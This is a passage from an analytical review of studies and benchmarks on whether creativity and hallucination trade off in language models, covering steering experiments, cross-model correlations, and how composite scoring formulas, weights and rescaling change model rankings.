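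In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues steered the models by altering their internal activity. They had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, once with a prompt that demanded originality and once with a plain prompt, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it writes pushes it towards creativity, and subtracting it pushes it away. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA and surprise in stories at five of the nine strengths they tried.

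| Steering strength | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1.5 | 50.2% | 0.036 | 48.0% | 0.062 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Creativity and accuracy generally trade off, but the size of the trade-off varies a lot. Steering Qwen to +2 lowered accuracy by 11.2 points and made its stories 5% more surprising, while steering it to −2 raised accuracy by 5 points and reduced surprise by 27%. Other settings improved neither measure over the unsteered model. At +1.5, both models were less accurate and their stories were slightly less surprising, though the difference in surprise is small enough that it may be noise. At −1.5, Llama's surprise fell by over a quarter with no gain in accuracy.

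Glazer and colleagues also compared the creativity direction with a hallucination direction, which they calculated from right and wrong quiz answers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they compared the creativity direction with one for positive versus negative film reviews. The similarity was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. The control should be near 0, so the Qwen figure suggests that directions calculated this way can align or oppose each other for reasons unrelated to their labels.

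It is also unclear what the steering direction represents. The prompts for original stories included an instruction to avoid the most obvious story. With the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", for example, the story could not be about filling up a car. Steering in this direction may just make the model avoid the obvious, which would make its stories more surprising but its quiz answers less accurate. This would also explain why the same steering raised Llama's score from 19.3 to 28.6 on a test of finding unusual uses for common objects. The experiment shows a conflict between accuracy and unexpectedness, but surprise doesn't measure a story's quality, since five unrelated sentences would also score well on it.

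Other studies that vary the settings of one model also mostly find a trade-off. Creativity and hallucination rose together in a layer-by-layer study by He and colleagues, while in HIC-Bench the relationship varied by task. Yang, Si and colleagues tested ways of choosing the next token in conversations where the model had a passage of background facts, in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*. An LLM judge rated 86.9% of Llama 2's replies faithful to the passage when the model always took the most probable token. Picking at random from the few most probable tokens raised its score for varied wording from 31.4 to 36.2 but lowered the share of faithful replies to 75.3%.

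The researchers then tried their own method, which runs the model with and without the passage and mixes the two predictions, relying more on the passage when the two disagree. This raised faithfulness to 90.8%, with a variety score of 35.6. Both scores were higher than when the model always took the most probable token, so the trade-off in the first test came from the way of choosing tokens. The title's claim to have broken the trade-off is a little too strong, because a third score, for using the facts without copying them, was lower with the new method (29.9) than with random choice (34.5). It was about the same as with the most probable token.

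If creativity and hallucination were firmly tied together, any method that reduces hallucination should also reduce creativity. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected to find this, and didn't. They applied three such methods to models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them and revise. It raised divergent creativity, the ability to produce varied and unusual ideas, in most models. The gain on a programming test was 2–4% for two mid-sized models and up to 12.5% for the smallest.
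- DoLa subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer of the model from those of the last one. It lowered divergent creativity slightly, usually by less than 3%, but by about 8% for the smallest model on a story test.
- Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to read, made little consistent difference. The documents were coding tutorials that didn't suit the problems well, so this was a weak test.

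Convergent creativity, which on the programming test means a program that works and respects all the constraints, barely changed under any of the methods.

Banerjee and colleagues show that methods with the same purpose can have opposite effects on creativity. But they didn't measure hallucination in these experiments, so verification may have made the programs and stories more varied without making them more accurate. Their measures of divergent creativity also ignore quality. The programming measure is the share of techniques in a program that none of about 30 human solutions used, so a program that doesn't work can still score well. The story measure is how rarely the text repeats a sequence of words.

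In a follow-up experiment, Banerjee and colleagues strengthened the layers that best predicted unusual programs and weakened the ones that predicted them worst. Divergent creativity rose in the Llama and Qwen models, and convergent creativity did not fall. Convergent creativity on this test requires a working program, so novelty rose without a loss of correctness. However, writing working code is a different kind of accuracy from knowing facts, and Glazer and colleagues tested only factual knowledge.

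### Evidence from comparing 79 models

The main evidence against a conflict comes from Whiteboard, in which Tang and colleagues gave 79 models from 18 providers the same 80 tasks, with reasoning modes off. Software scored each answer for imagination and hallucination using fixed rules and no LLM judge.

The central idea is a support gate, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well an answer stays within what the prompt allows. The software multiplies this number by a score for how far the answer departs from common ones, so a clever repair that ignores the limits on tools and materials loses credit. Tang and colleagues also report the scores without the gate, and a third version that subtracts part of the hallucination score from the imagination score.

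Comparing seven types of imagination with nine types of hallucination in all three versions gives 189 correlations. Of these, 23 passed the statistical tests, and 22 were negative. Models that were better at a type of imagination usually hallucinated less in the matching way. For example, models that wrote better stories from a fact sheet added fewer unsupported details (a correlation of −0.60 without the gate). The only positive correlation among the 23, at 0.27, barely passed.

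The 22 correlations cover only nine of the 63 possible pairs, because many are different versions of the same pair, so the count makes the result look broader than it is. Fifty-three pairs showed no reliable relationship in either direction.

Some of the negative correlation may also be built into the scores. If a model gets credit for imagination only when it keeps to the facts, and a hallucination mark when it doesn't, the two scores will tend to move in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues describe the strongest pairs as one operation seen from two sides. The strongest correlation, −0.81, comes from the version that subtracts hallucination from imagination, which would lower any correlation. The version that neither requires accuracy for imagination credit nor subtracts hallucination is the least affected by this problem. All six of its surviving correlations are negative, but it is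 also the least stable version. When Tang and colleagues left out one provider's models at a time, as few as one of those six (17%) survived.

The two scores are not mirror images, though. One task asked what would follow if footsteps glowed for a minute and everything else stayed normal. An answer that proposed security systems to detect the glow got the top mark for imagination and also the top mark for breaking the rules of the premise. (The second mark seems harsh, since an ordinary camera can detect a glow.)

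Human ratings are a useful check on the software's scores because people don't apply its formulas. Whiteboard's two annotators rated the answers from 0 to 4 for imagination and for unsupported content. Across models, the correlation between their two ratings was −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the software's overall scores. The 95% confidence interval for the human ratings, −0.37 to +0.11, is consistent with a moderate negative relationship or none, but makes a strong conflict unlikely. The annotators accepted about a fifth of the unsupported content of every type, so there was no sign that any type was productive and that a scorer should reward it.

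Tang and colleagues added a safeguard against models that gain imagination points by making things up. If a type of imagination correlates with a harmful type of hallucination across the 79 models, that type of imagination counts for less in a "purified" total. No type met this condition, so the purified total equals the ordinary one. The safeguard probably wouldn't catch a future model that inflates its score this way, although Tang and colleagues expect it to. One such model among 79 would hardly affect the correlation that triggers the safeguard, and any change in weight would apply to all models alike.

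Much of the overall relationship seems to come from general ability. When Tang and colleagues adjusted for how capable each model was, the correlation shrank from −0.41 to −0.09. This seriously weakens the case that imagination itself prevents hallucination, and with it the paper's description of imagination as an antidote. It matters much less for ranking models, because if capable models are both more imaginative and more accurate, they rank above weaker ones however the two scores are weighted, whatever the reason for the link.

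### How the results fit together

Glazer and colleagues pushed one model towards creativity, and its accuracy fell. Tang and colleagues compared different models and found that the more imaginative ones hallucinated less, or at least no more. These results can both be true, just as a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes even though good typists are both faster and more accurate than bad ones. Tang and colleagues call their finding a "within-model regularity", but all their correlations are between models. They also checked each task separately, and the correlation was negative in all 55 tasks with enough variation. That rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but the comparison is still between models.

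The two studies also measured different things. Glazer and colleagues rewarded unexpected turns in stories, then tested the models' accuracy on quiz questions, which leave nothing to invent. Tang and colleagues rewarded invention that the prompt allowed and checked the same answers for errors. A model that habitually avoids the obvious would score higher on the first measure of creativity but gain little on the second. If creativity means novelty combined with value, Whiteboard's measure is closer to it, but because that measure includes a check on the facts, it will almost automatically agree with accuracy to some extent.

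Changing one model's settings and scoring the same answers for both creativity and accuracy could separate these explanations. Whiteboard comes close to doing this. Tang and colleagues ran 43 of the models at a temperature of 0.85 and again at 0, and the correlation between imagination and hallucination went from −0.33 to −0.72. This could mean that random token choice hides a real difference in ability between models. But they don't report whether each model became more or less imaginative as its temperature fell, which is the point in dispute.

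For a ranking, the comparison between models matters most, because each model is usually run at only one setting. The evidence here doesn't support a general conflict, but the weights still matter. If imagination and hallucination scores each roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.41 between them means that in about 64% of pairs, one model is both more imaginative and less prone to hallucination. In the other 36%, the order depends on the weights. With the human figure of −0.14, the weights could decide about 45% of pairs.

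Those percentages assume perfect measurement, but Whiteboard's scores are far from precise. On imagination alone, its 80 tasks could reliably separate only 54 of the 1,653 pairs of models that Tang and colleagues tested. For most pairs, the scores can't show with confidence which model is more imaginative, let alone whether one dominates the other.

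## How a formula turns two measurements into a ranking

When one model is more creative and another more accurate, their order depends on the formula that combines the two scores. The simplest formula is a weighted sum. If novelty and accuracy both run from 0 to 1, the weighted sum is:

Score = w × novelty + (1 − w) × accuracy

The novelty weight, w, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only accuracy counts, and at 1 only novelty does.

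### Exchange rates and break-even weights

One more unit of novelty adds w, the novelty weight, to the score, and one less unit of accuracy subtracts 1 − w. A model can therefore gain one unit of novelty, lose w / (1 − w) units of accuracy, and keep the same score. This ratio, the exchange rate, is 1 when w is 0.5, 4 when w is 0.8, and 9 when w is 0.9. It climbs steeply near the top of the scale, where raising w from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the loss of accuracy that a given gain in novelty can offset.

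Suppose model A scores 0.60 for novelty and 0.70 for accuracy, and model B scores 0.40 and 0.85. A leads by 0.20 on novelty, and B leads by 0.15 on accuracy. The two models tie when these leads are worth the same:

w × 0.20 = (1 − w) × 0.15

The solution, the break-even weight, is 0.15 / (0.20 + 0.15), or about 0.43. B ranks first at any lower weight and A at any higher one. For any pair in which each model leads on one component, the break-even weight is the accuracy gap divided by the sum of the two gaps.

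The exchange rate at break-even is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75, which is easier to interpret than the weight of 0.43. If accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, A makes 15 more errors than B per hundred questions. Anyone who thinks a 0.20 gain in novelty is worth those 15 errors should prefer A.

The break-even weight is only as precise as the scores. If A's true novelty is 0.55 instead of 0.60, the break-even weight rises to 0.50, and A no longer leads at equal weights. Judges of novelty could easily be off by that much, so a ranking is unreliable if the chosen weight is close to break-even.

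If one model scores higher than the other on both measurements, they have no break-even weight between 0 and 1. Model D, with 0.35 for novelty and 0.70 for accuracy, scores lower than B on both, and the formula gives a break-even weight of 0.15 / (−0.05 + 0.15) = 1.5, which is above the maximum weight of 1.

Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that the weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates that depend on the units, so it is a mistake to choose them by how important each component is, as people often do. In their example, an index ranks countries by GDP and by the percentage of species they protect, and €100 million of extra GDP makes up for protecting one percentage point fewer species. For a country of a million people, that is €100 per head. Munda and Nardo then divide each figure by the highest in the group, a common way to remove units.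 The €100 million becomes 0.001 of the top GDP, but the €100 becomes about 0.003 of the top GDP per head. To keep the same trade-off, the index needs a different weight for GDP per head than for total GDP, even though people's views of how important GDP is haven't changed.

Munda and Nardo accept only one way to set the weights in a sum: asking people how much of one quality they would give up for another. Suppose a user would let B's accuracy fall from 0.85 to as low as 0.75 if its novelty rose from 0.40 to 0.60. That user trades 0.5 points of accuracy for each point of novelty, which makes the novelty weight one third, so the user should prefer B to A. The same user might well have called novelty and accuracy "equally important", and equal weights would have put A first.

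*ParetoChat* (2026) describes a test of a system, also called ParetoChat, that turns plain-language requests into weights and other settings. A user who was assigning orders to couriers asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. The system gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and pickup time a weight of 0.1, and found a plan with 288 minutes of delay. When the user asked for less delay, the system changed the weights to 0.9 and 0.05 and found a plan with 285 minutes of delay but 35 more minutes of pickup time. (A third component was the same in both plans.) The second plan adds about 12 minutes of pickup time for each minute of delay it saves. The first pair of weights allows at most 8 added minutes per minute saved, and the second allows 18, so a weight of 0.8 on delay was still too low to select the plan with less delay.

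### A model that no weight puts first

A third model, C, scores 0.49 for novelty and 0.77 for accuracy. Neither A nor B dominates it, because it is more accurate than A and more novel than B. Yet C can't come first at any weight, because it beats A only at novelty weights below 0.39 and B only at novelty weights above 0.47.

On a graph of novelty against accuracy, C lies just below the straight line between A and B. At C's level of novelty, the line is at an accuracy of about 0.78. If C were accurate enough to lie slightly above the line, it would rank first under some weights. *ParetoChat* gives the general rule that a weighted sum can find only "supported" options, so it misses an option like C even though no other option dominates it.

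The same paper describes setting a minimum for one component and maximizing the other, which can rank C first. A minimum accuracy of 0.75 excludes A, and C then ranks first because it is more novel than B. A minimum of 0.80 would leave only B, and a minimum of 0.70 would put A first.

Whether C should rank first depends on what the user needs. A weighted sum alone never ranks C first, which is right for a user who would always trade accuracy for novelty at the same rate. A floor suits a user who has no use for a model below a certain accuracy. But if only novelty counts above the floor, a model with 0.50 for novelty and 0.76 for accuracy beats one with 0.49 and 0.99, and few users would want that ranking. One solution is to remove the models below the floor and rank the rest by a weighted sum. With a floor of 0.75, C then comes first only if the novelty weight is above 0.47.

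A stricter alternative is to rank by accuracy and use novelty only to break ties, which would put B first. But two models seldom have exactly the same accuracy, so novelty would rarely affect the ranking.

### Sums, products and minimums

In a weighted sum, enough novelty can make up for almost any amount of error. At equal weights, a model with perfect novelty and no correct answers scores 0.5, the same as a model that scores 0.5 on both measures. Other formulas limit this effect. The table compares model P, which scores 0.90 on novelty and 0.30 on accuracy, with model Q, which scores 0.55 and 0.60.

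| Rule | P | Q | Can novelty make up for error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.600 | 0.575 | Yes, always at the same rate |
| Product | 0.270 | 0.330 | Partly, but less as accuracy falls |
| Harmonic mean | 0.450 | 0.574 | Partly, and the rate falls faster |
| Minimum of the two | 0.300 | 0.550 | Not if accuracy is the lower score |
| Accuracy floor of 0.5, then novelty | Excluded | 0.550 | Not below the floor, but fully above it |

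P ranks first only under the sum. Under the product, the exchange rate for small changes is accuracy divided by novelty. This is 0.33 for P, so a small gain in novelty makes up for a loss of accuracy only a third as large. For Q the rate is 1.09. The product therefore favours balanced models, and the harmonic mean favours them more strongly because its exchange rate is the square of the product's.

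A weighted product raises novelty to the power w and accuracy to the power 1 − w. A plain product ranks models in the same order as a weighted product with w at 0.5, so it implicitly gives novelty and accuracy equal weight. P and Q tie when the novelty weight is about 0.58 with a product and 0.46 with a sum. Someone who wanted P to win could use a product and raise the novelty weight to 0.6.

Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, points out that strong scores in a sum can hide a severe shortfall, while a single zero reduces a whole product to zero. The scale's starting point therefore matters when scores are multiplied. With marks from 1 to 5, the invented story about blue roads in Copenhagen gets 5 × 1 = 5 and the auction of departure times gets 4 × 4 = 16. If the same marks ran from 0 to 4, the story would get 4 × 0 = 0 and the auction 3 × 3 = 9. The auction wins either way, but the story gets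 some credit on the first scale only because the lowest possible mark is 1.

The rule may matter less than the weights. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compared several rules on the same data about countries. The ranking by geometric mean, which is identical to the ranking by product, correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by ordinary average. A different set of weights lowered the correlation to 0.92, and two methods that derive the weights from the data lowered it to about 0.55. The rule mainly affected the two most lopsided countries. Among language models, it would matter most for lopsided models like P.

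Some creativity benchmarks already use these rules. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and Pan, 2025) defines novelty as the harmonic mean of the text's quality and the share of its word sequences that were not in the model's training data. The paper found that changing how a model generates text could raise this combined score, but only by making the text more original at the expense of quality. The harmonic mean limits how much a gain in one component can offset a loss in the other, but it still allows some offsetting, so a higher score doesn't mean that both components improved.

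### Combining scores answer by answer

The averages used so far for novelty and accuracy don't show whether a model's novel answers are also accurate. Suppose half of model X's answers are novel but inaccurate, and the other half are accurate but not novel. Half of model Y's answers are both novel and accurate, and the rest are neither. Both models average 0.5 for novelty and 0.5 for accuracy, so any formula that uses only the averages gives them the same score, even though only Y produces answers that are both novel and accurate.

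Multiplying the two scores for each answer and then averaging the results gives X a score of 0 and Y a score of 0.5. *CreativeBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, uses this method. Quality depends on whether the code runs correctly, and novelty, from 0 to 3, measures how far the code departs from a baseline solution. Code that fails scores 0, however unusual it is. Whiteboard's support gate works similarly. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) notes that, with multiplication, the same improvement in quality also raises the score more when novelty is high.

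A sum can't distinguish X from Y even if the scorer adds the marks for each answer before averaging, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. For a benchmark meant to find useful new ideas, this limitation seems a better reason to multiply than the effect on lopsided models.

### A score for variety among correct answers

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, use a sum but define creativity so that false answers can't earn credit for it. They took questions with at least three correct answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and drew 50 answers to each from a model. They grouped the correct answers by meaning and counted the groups. That count is the creativity score, and the hallucination score is the share of answers that are wrong. The two go into one formula:

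Balanced score = w_c × S_C + w_h × (1 − S_H)

S_C is creativity after rescaling, S_H is the hallucination score, and He and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

Suppose a model is asked 50 times to name a moon of Jupiter, and it answers Europa 30 times, Io 10 times and Titan 10 times. Titan orbits Saturn, so the model has two distinct correct answers and an error rate of 20%. If it had answered Ganymede instead of Titan, it would have had three distinct correct answers and no errors. The score rewards variety only among correct answers, so an invented moon would have earned no credit.

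He et al. rightly call their definition of creativity narrow. Ganymede is a correct answer that anyone could look up, so the count measures how widely a model draws on what it knows, not whether it can come up with something new.

The researchers tested four Llama models at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. They measured both scores at different layers to see how the balance changes as the model forms an answer. Creativity and hallucination rose together from layer to layer, and this pattern also held across models and model sizes. This is striking because the definition makes a joint rise harder to achieve. With 50 answers per question, every wrong answer leaves one fewer chance to give another correct one.

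When creativity and accuracy were weighted equally, the layer with the best balanced score tended to come earlier in the larger models, but this result depends on the weights. If later layers give more variety and more errors, a higher weight on creativity would favour a later layer, and a higher weight on accuracy would favour an earlier one. The trade-off between creativity and accuracy doesn't depend on the weights, so it is a more reliable finding than the position of the best layer.

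### How rescaling changes the exchange rate

A count of distinct answers can be any whole number, while an error rate lies between 0 and 1. To combine them, He and colleagues rescale the counts with the min–max method, which subtracts the lowest count in the group from each count and divides the result by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The lowest count becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They do not say which group they use, and the choice can decide a ranking.

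Suppose model J gives 10 distinct correct answers and has an accuracy of 0.70, while model K gives 6 and has an accuracy of 0.85. A third model has the lowest count in the group, 2. J's rescaled count is (10 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 1, and K's is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. If a model with a count of 42 then joins the group, the range grows from 8 to 40, and the rescaled counts fall to 0.2 for J and 0.1 for K.

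| Model | Count | Accuracy | Score at equal weights | Score after the new model joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 0.70 | 0.850 | 0.450 |
| K | 6 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.475 |

Adding the new model put K ahead of J, although neither of them changed and both weights stayed at 0.5. The new model lowered the value of each distinct answer. Before it joined, one extra answer was worth as much as a 0.125 (1/8) gain in accuracy, and afterwards it was worth 0.025 (1/40). J's four extra answers therefore no longer outweigh K's 0.15 lead in accuracy. The break-even weight on creativity rose from 0.23 to 0.60. Any newcomer with 29 or more distinct answers would have reversed the order.

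*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science tasks, uses min–max scaling within a group, so the best model on each task gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In a study of how to choose a supplier, Edalatpanah found that adding an option that was worse than an existing one in every respect changed the order of the other options. The order did not change when the top and bottom of each scale stayed fixed.

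Multiplying min–max scaled scores makes the problem worse. The model with the lowest creativity in the group gets 0 for creativity, so its product is 0 regardless of its accuracy, and it can come last even if it is nearly as creative as the rest.

Replacing scores with ranks doesn't solve the problem. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example with win rates, the share of other models that a model beats. Model A scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests, and model B scores 12, 12 and 8, so B beats A on two of the three. If a worse model with 9, 9 and 9 joins, A beats it on all three tests and B beats it on two, which makes A's and B's average win rates equal. If another model with the same scores as the third joins, A takes the lead.

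A better remedy is to fix the ends of the scale in advance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for a score that combines many benchmarks. The developers chose two reference scores for each benchmark, set the lower to 0 and the upper to 1, and allowed results outside that range. If we applied this method to J and K with references of 2 and 10, the new model would get a 5 for creativity, and J would stay ahead of K.

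But the references determine the exchange rate. With an upper reference of 10, a distinct answer is worth 0.125 of accuracy, and with one of 42 it is worth 0.025, as before. Choosing the references therefore sets part of the weight. Reflection AI raised the upper reference as stronger models became available, and warns that combined scores are comparable only if they use the same references. If a benchmark publishes its weights but not its references, readers can't work out the exchange rate.

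### Checking facts before giving credit

CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), checks the facts first and then gives credit for creativity only to answers that pass, with no novelty weight. Each of its 931 questions asks a model for as many different paths as it can give between two things, where each path is a chain of links. For example, one question asks for paths between the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One path is that Vettel drove for the team Scuderia Toro Rosso, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner.

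The score, called creative utility, works as follows:

1. An LLM judge checks every link. If any link is false, the quality of the whole path is 0.
2. If all links are true, the judge estimates how many people or things could fill either end of each link. A link that fits at most ten gets 5 points, and one that fits 5,000 or more gets 1. Being someone's stepfather is a strong link, and being a citizen of the same country is usually a weak one.
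3. The quality of the path is the score of its weakest link.
4. The scorer multiplies the quality by the distance in meaning between the path and the most similar path already counted. The distance runs from 0 to 1, so a paraphrase adds almost nothing.
5. Later paths can also count for less, depending on a "patience" setting, γ, between 0 and 1.

As a formula, with the paths in an order that puts the most valuable ones first:

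Creative utility = Σ γ^(i−1) × quality of path i × distance to the nearest earlier path

Suppose a model gives three paths and the patience is 0.9. The first is true and has a quality of 4, so it adds 4 points. The second is true, has a quality of 3 and is at a distance of 0.5 from the first, so it adds 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35 points. The third would have had a quality of 5, but one of its links is false, so it adds nothing. The total is 5.35.

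A path with a false link scores zero, however novel it is. But false paths don't lower the model's overall score. A model that gives ten true paths and ninety false ones scores the same as a model that gives only the ten true ones, although the first would be less useful to someone who had to check all hundred paths.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored worst of the models tested, partly because it tended to withhold answers that might be wrong. Withholding them would help under a rule that subtracts points for errors. Of the prompting methods Wadhwa and colleagues tried, sampling several independent sets of paths raised scores the most, as expected if extra paths can add points but never subtract them.

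GPT-5.5 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. With patience set to 1, which counts later paths in full, the highest scores were around 18. One path can earn up to 5 points, so four good paths could be enough to reach 18, although Wadhwa and colleagues take that score to mean that a model found at least 18 paths per question on average.

To validate the fact-checking, one of the researchers looked up 346 links on the web and compared the results with the judge's. The judge caught 94% of the 72 false links but also rejected about 23% of the 274 true ones. A path gets credit only if every link passes, so if these wrong rejections are independent, a path of three true links has about a 46% chance of getting any credit.

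The judge was also more often wrong about little-known people and things. For example, it rejected a true link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann because it failed to identify any musician called Rick McPhail. Unusual connections often involve little-known people, so a strict fact-check can penalize novelty as well as error. This probably affects the ranking less than the scores, since every model faces the same judge, but it would hurt a model that specialized in obscure connections.

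Two of the researchers also rated the creativity of the answers to 105 questions. Their average ratings correlated moderately with creative utility (0.55). Because the raters had helped design the benchmark, independent raters might agree less with its scores.

The strongest evidence for the formula is that it makes the ranking depend much less on the choice of judge. Wadhwa and colleagues rescored six model set-ups on 165 questions, using three LLM judges that each answered narrow questions and a formula that combined their judgments. All three judges produced the same ranking. When the judges instead gave a single overall creativity rating, GPT-5 came third, fourth or fifth, depending on the judge. Agreement between the judges on individual answers was 0.76 with the formula and 0.31 with the overall rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

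## The Intelligent-Fidelity Score and its reversed ranking

Unlike CREATE, HIC-Bench lets users set the weight given to novelty in its composite score, the Intelligent-Fidelity Score (IFS). The model that ranks first at a high novelty weight ranks last at a low one. Yang and colleagues, who created the benchmark, publish the rates used to calculate the scores, so anyone can recompute the ranking at any weight and see what causes the reversal.

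### The test and the formula

Each of HIC-Bench's 100 tasks combines a principle from Wikipedia with a practical problem. One task is to design a wing that uses Bernoulli's principle to increase lift, and another is to find a way to prevent cybercrime with social network analysis. The tasks cover ten fields: quantum physics, artificial intelligence, biomedicine, environmental science, materials, energy, neuroscience, communications technology, aerospace and social science. Each model answered every task ten times, so each rate below is a share of 1,000 answers.

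The six models, released in 2024 and early 2025, are OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. R1 is the only one built to reason at length before it answers. The ranking is still useful for understanding how the formula behaves, but not for choosing a model today, because newer models have replaced all six.

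The main results come from what Yang and colleagues call the strict prompt. It asks for a novel idea that is feasible, valuable and free of contradictions. The formula is:

IFS = w1 × IH + w2 × (1 − DH − IH)

IH is the share of intelligent hallucinations, which are answers that score high on originality and value and at least middling on feasibility. DH is the share of defective hallucinations, which are false, illogical or irrelevant to the question. The rest, 1 − DH − IH, is the share of neutral answers. The two weights sum to 1, and w1 is the novelty weight.

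The IFS can be read as the average number of points per answer. An intelligent hallucination earns w1 points, a neutral answer earns w2, and a defective one earns nothing.

Yang and colleagues set w1 to 0.9 for uses that depend on innovation, 0.1 for uses that depend on accuracy, and 0.6, the default, for a balance of the two.

### The scores at three settings

The table gives the published rates under the strict prompt and the resulting scores, with each model's rank in brackets. The scores at 0.6 match the published ones. Yang and colleagues show scores for the other two settings only as bars in a chart, so those columns are calculated from the published rates.

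| Model | IH | DH | Neutral | IFS, w1 = 0.9 | IFS, w1 = 0.6 | IFS, w1 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 0.520 (1) | 0.500 (1) | 0.468 (6) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 3.2% | 83.4% | 0.204 (2) | 0.414 (2=) | 0.764 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 1.3% | 89.1% | 0.176 (3) | 0.414 (2=) | 0.812 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% | 1.7% | 90.3% | 0.162 (4) | 0.409 (4) | 0.821 (2) |
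| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% | 8.7% | 86.1% | 0.133 (5) | 0.376 (6) | 0.780 (4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% | 5.0% | 92.1% | 0.118 (6) | 0.386 (5) | 0.832 (1) |

R1 drops from first to last, and GPT-4o-mini rises from last to first. R1's score barely changes because its answers split almost evenly between intelligent hallucinations, which lose value, and neutral answers, which go from 0.1 points each to 0.9. The other models overtake it because more than four-fifths of their answers are neutral.

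When w1 is 0.9, the models rank from the highest IH rate to the lowest. When w1 is 0.1, the order reverses, except that Qwen2.5-14B places fourth instead of second because of its defects.

R1 ranks first when the novelty weight, w1, is above 0.50 and last when it is below about 0.46, so lowering the weight slightly, from 0.51 to 0.45, would move R1 from the top of the table to the bottom. GPT-4o leads from 0.50 down to 0.43, then Qwen2.5-72B down to 0.26, then GPT-4o-mini.

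### Why DeepSeek-R1 falls

Collecting the terms of the formula shows what happens at 0.5:

IFS = w2 − w2 × DH + (w1 − w2) × IH

The first term is the same for every model. The second subtracts points for defects. The third adds points for intelligent hallucinations only if w1 is larger than w2. If w1 is below 0.5, the third term is negative, and the score penalizes the answers HIC-Bench was designed to reward.

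At the accuracy setting, replacing a neutral answer with a defective one loses 0.9 points, and replacing it with an intelligent hallucination loses 0.8. R1 starts from 0.9, loses 0.011 for its defects and 0.421 for its intelligent hallucinations, and ends with 0.468. GPT-4o-mini loses 0.045 for its defects, about four times as much as R1, but only 0.023 for its intelligent hallucinations.

Yang and colleagues instead attribute R1's low score to trouble maintaining precision, which they say makes the model less suitable where accuracy matters. But R1 has the lowest measured DH rate of the six models, and GPT-4o-mini, which ranks first at this setting, has the second highest. Defects account for less than 3% of the points R1 loses.

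When w1 is 0.1, a model that gave an original, valuable and feasible idea every time would score 0.1, the same as a model that gave eight defective answers for every neutral one. The highest possible score, 0.9, goes to a model that gives only neutral answers, with no mistakes and no very good ideas.

The formula behaves this way because w2 multiplies the share of neutral answers, not accuracy. Neutral answers are those that fit neither of the other two categories, and Yang and colleagues call them "neutral noise". Many are probably sound but ordinary suggestions, which partly fail a task that asks for something novel. Raising w2 therefore rewards a model for being unremarkable as well as for being right.

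### Should intelligent hallucinations count as errors?

Yang and colleagues reply that an intelligent hallucination "remains a form of hallucination", however useful to science, and that users shouldn't mistake it for fact. They argue that R1's high IH rate may make it unsuitable for biomedicine despite its creativity, because inaccurate output could do harm. If an untested idea is as unwelcome as a false one, the score should subtract points for both, as it does when w1 is 0.1.

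The point has some merit, since a doctor who asks for the standard dose of a drug doesn't want a novel answer. But HIC-Bench's prompt asks every model to "propose novel concepts or methods", so R1's high IH rate shows that it followed the prompt. The benchmark has no tasks that ask for established facts, so it can't show whether R1 would speculate on those too. The IH label also isn't evidence that an answer is false, because it includes no check on truth.

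Yang and colleagues also cite R1's high hallucination rate on a separate test, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara is a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. It gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and asked for a concise summary that used only the facts in the passage. A trained detector called HHEM then judged whether each summary contained anything that the passage didn't support. The rates cover the 831 documents that every model summarized. In August 2025, the leaderboard included all six of HIC-Bench's models:

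| Model | Vectara hallucination rate | HIC-Bench DH | HIC-Bench IH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 1.2% | 52.6% |

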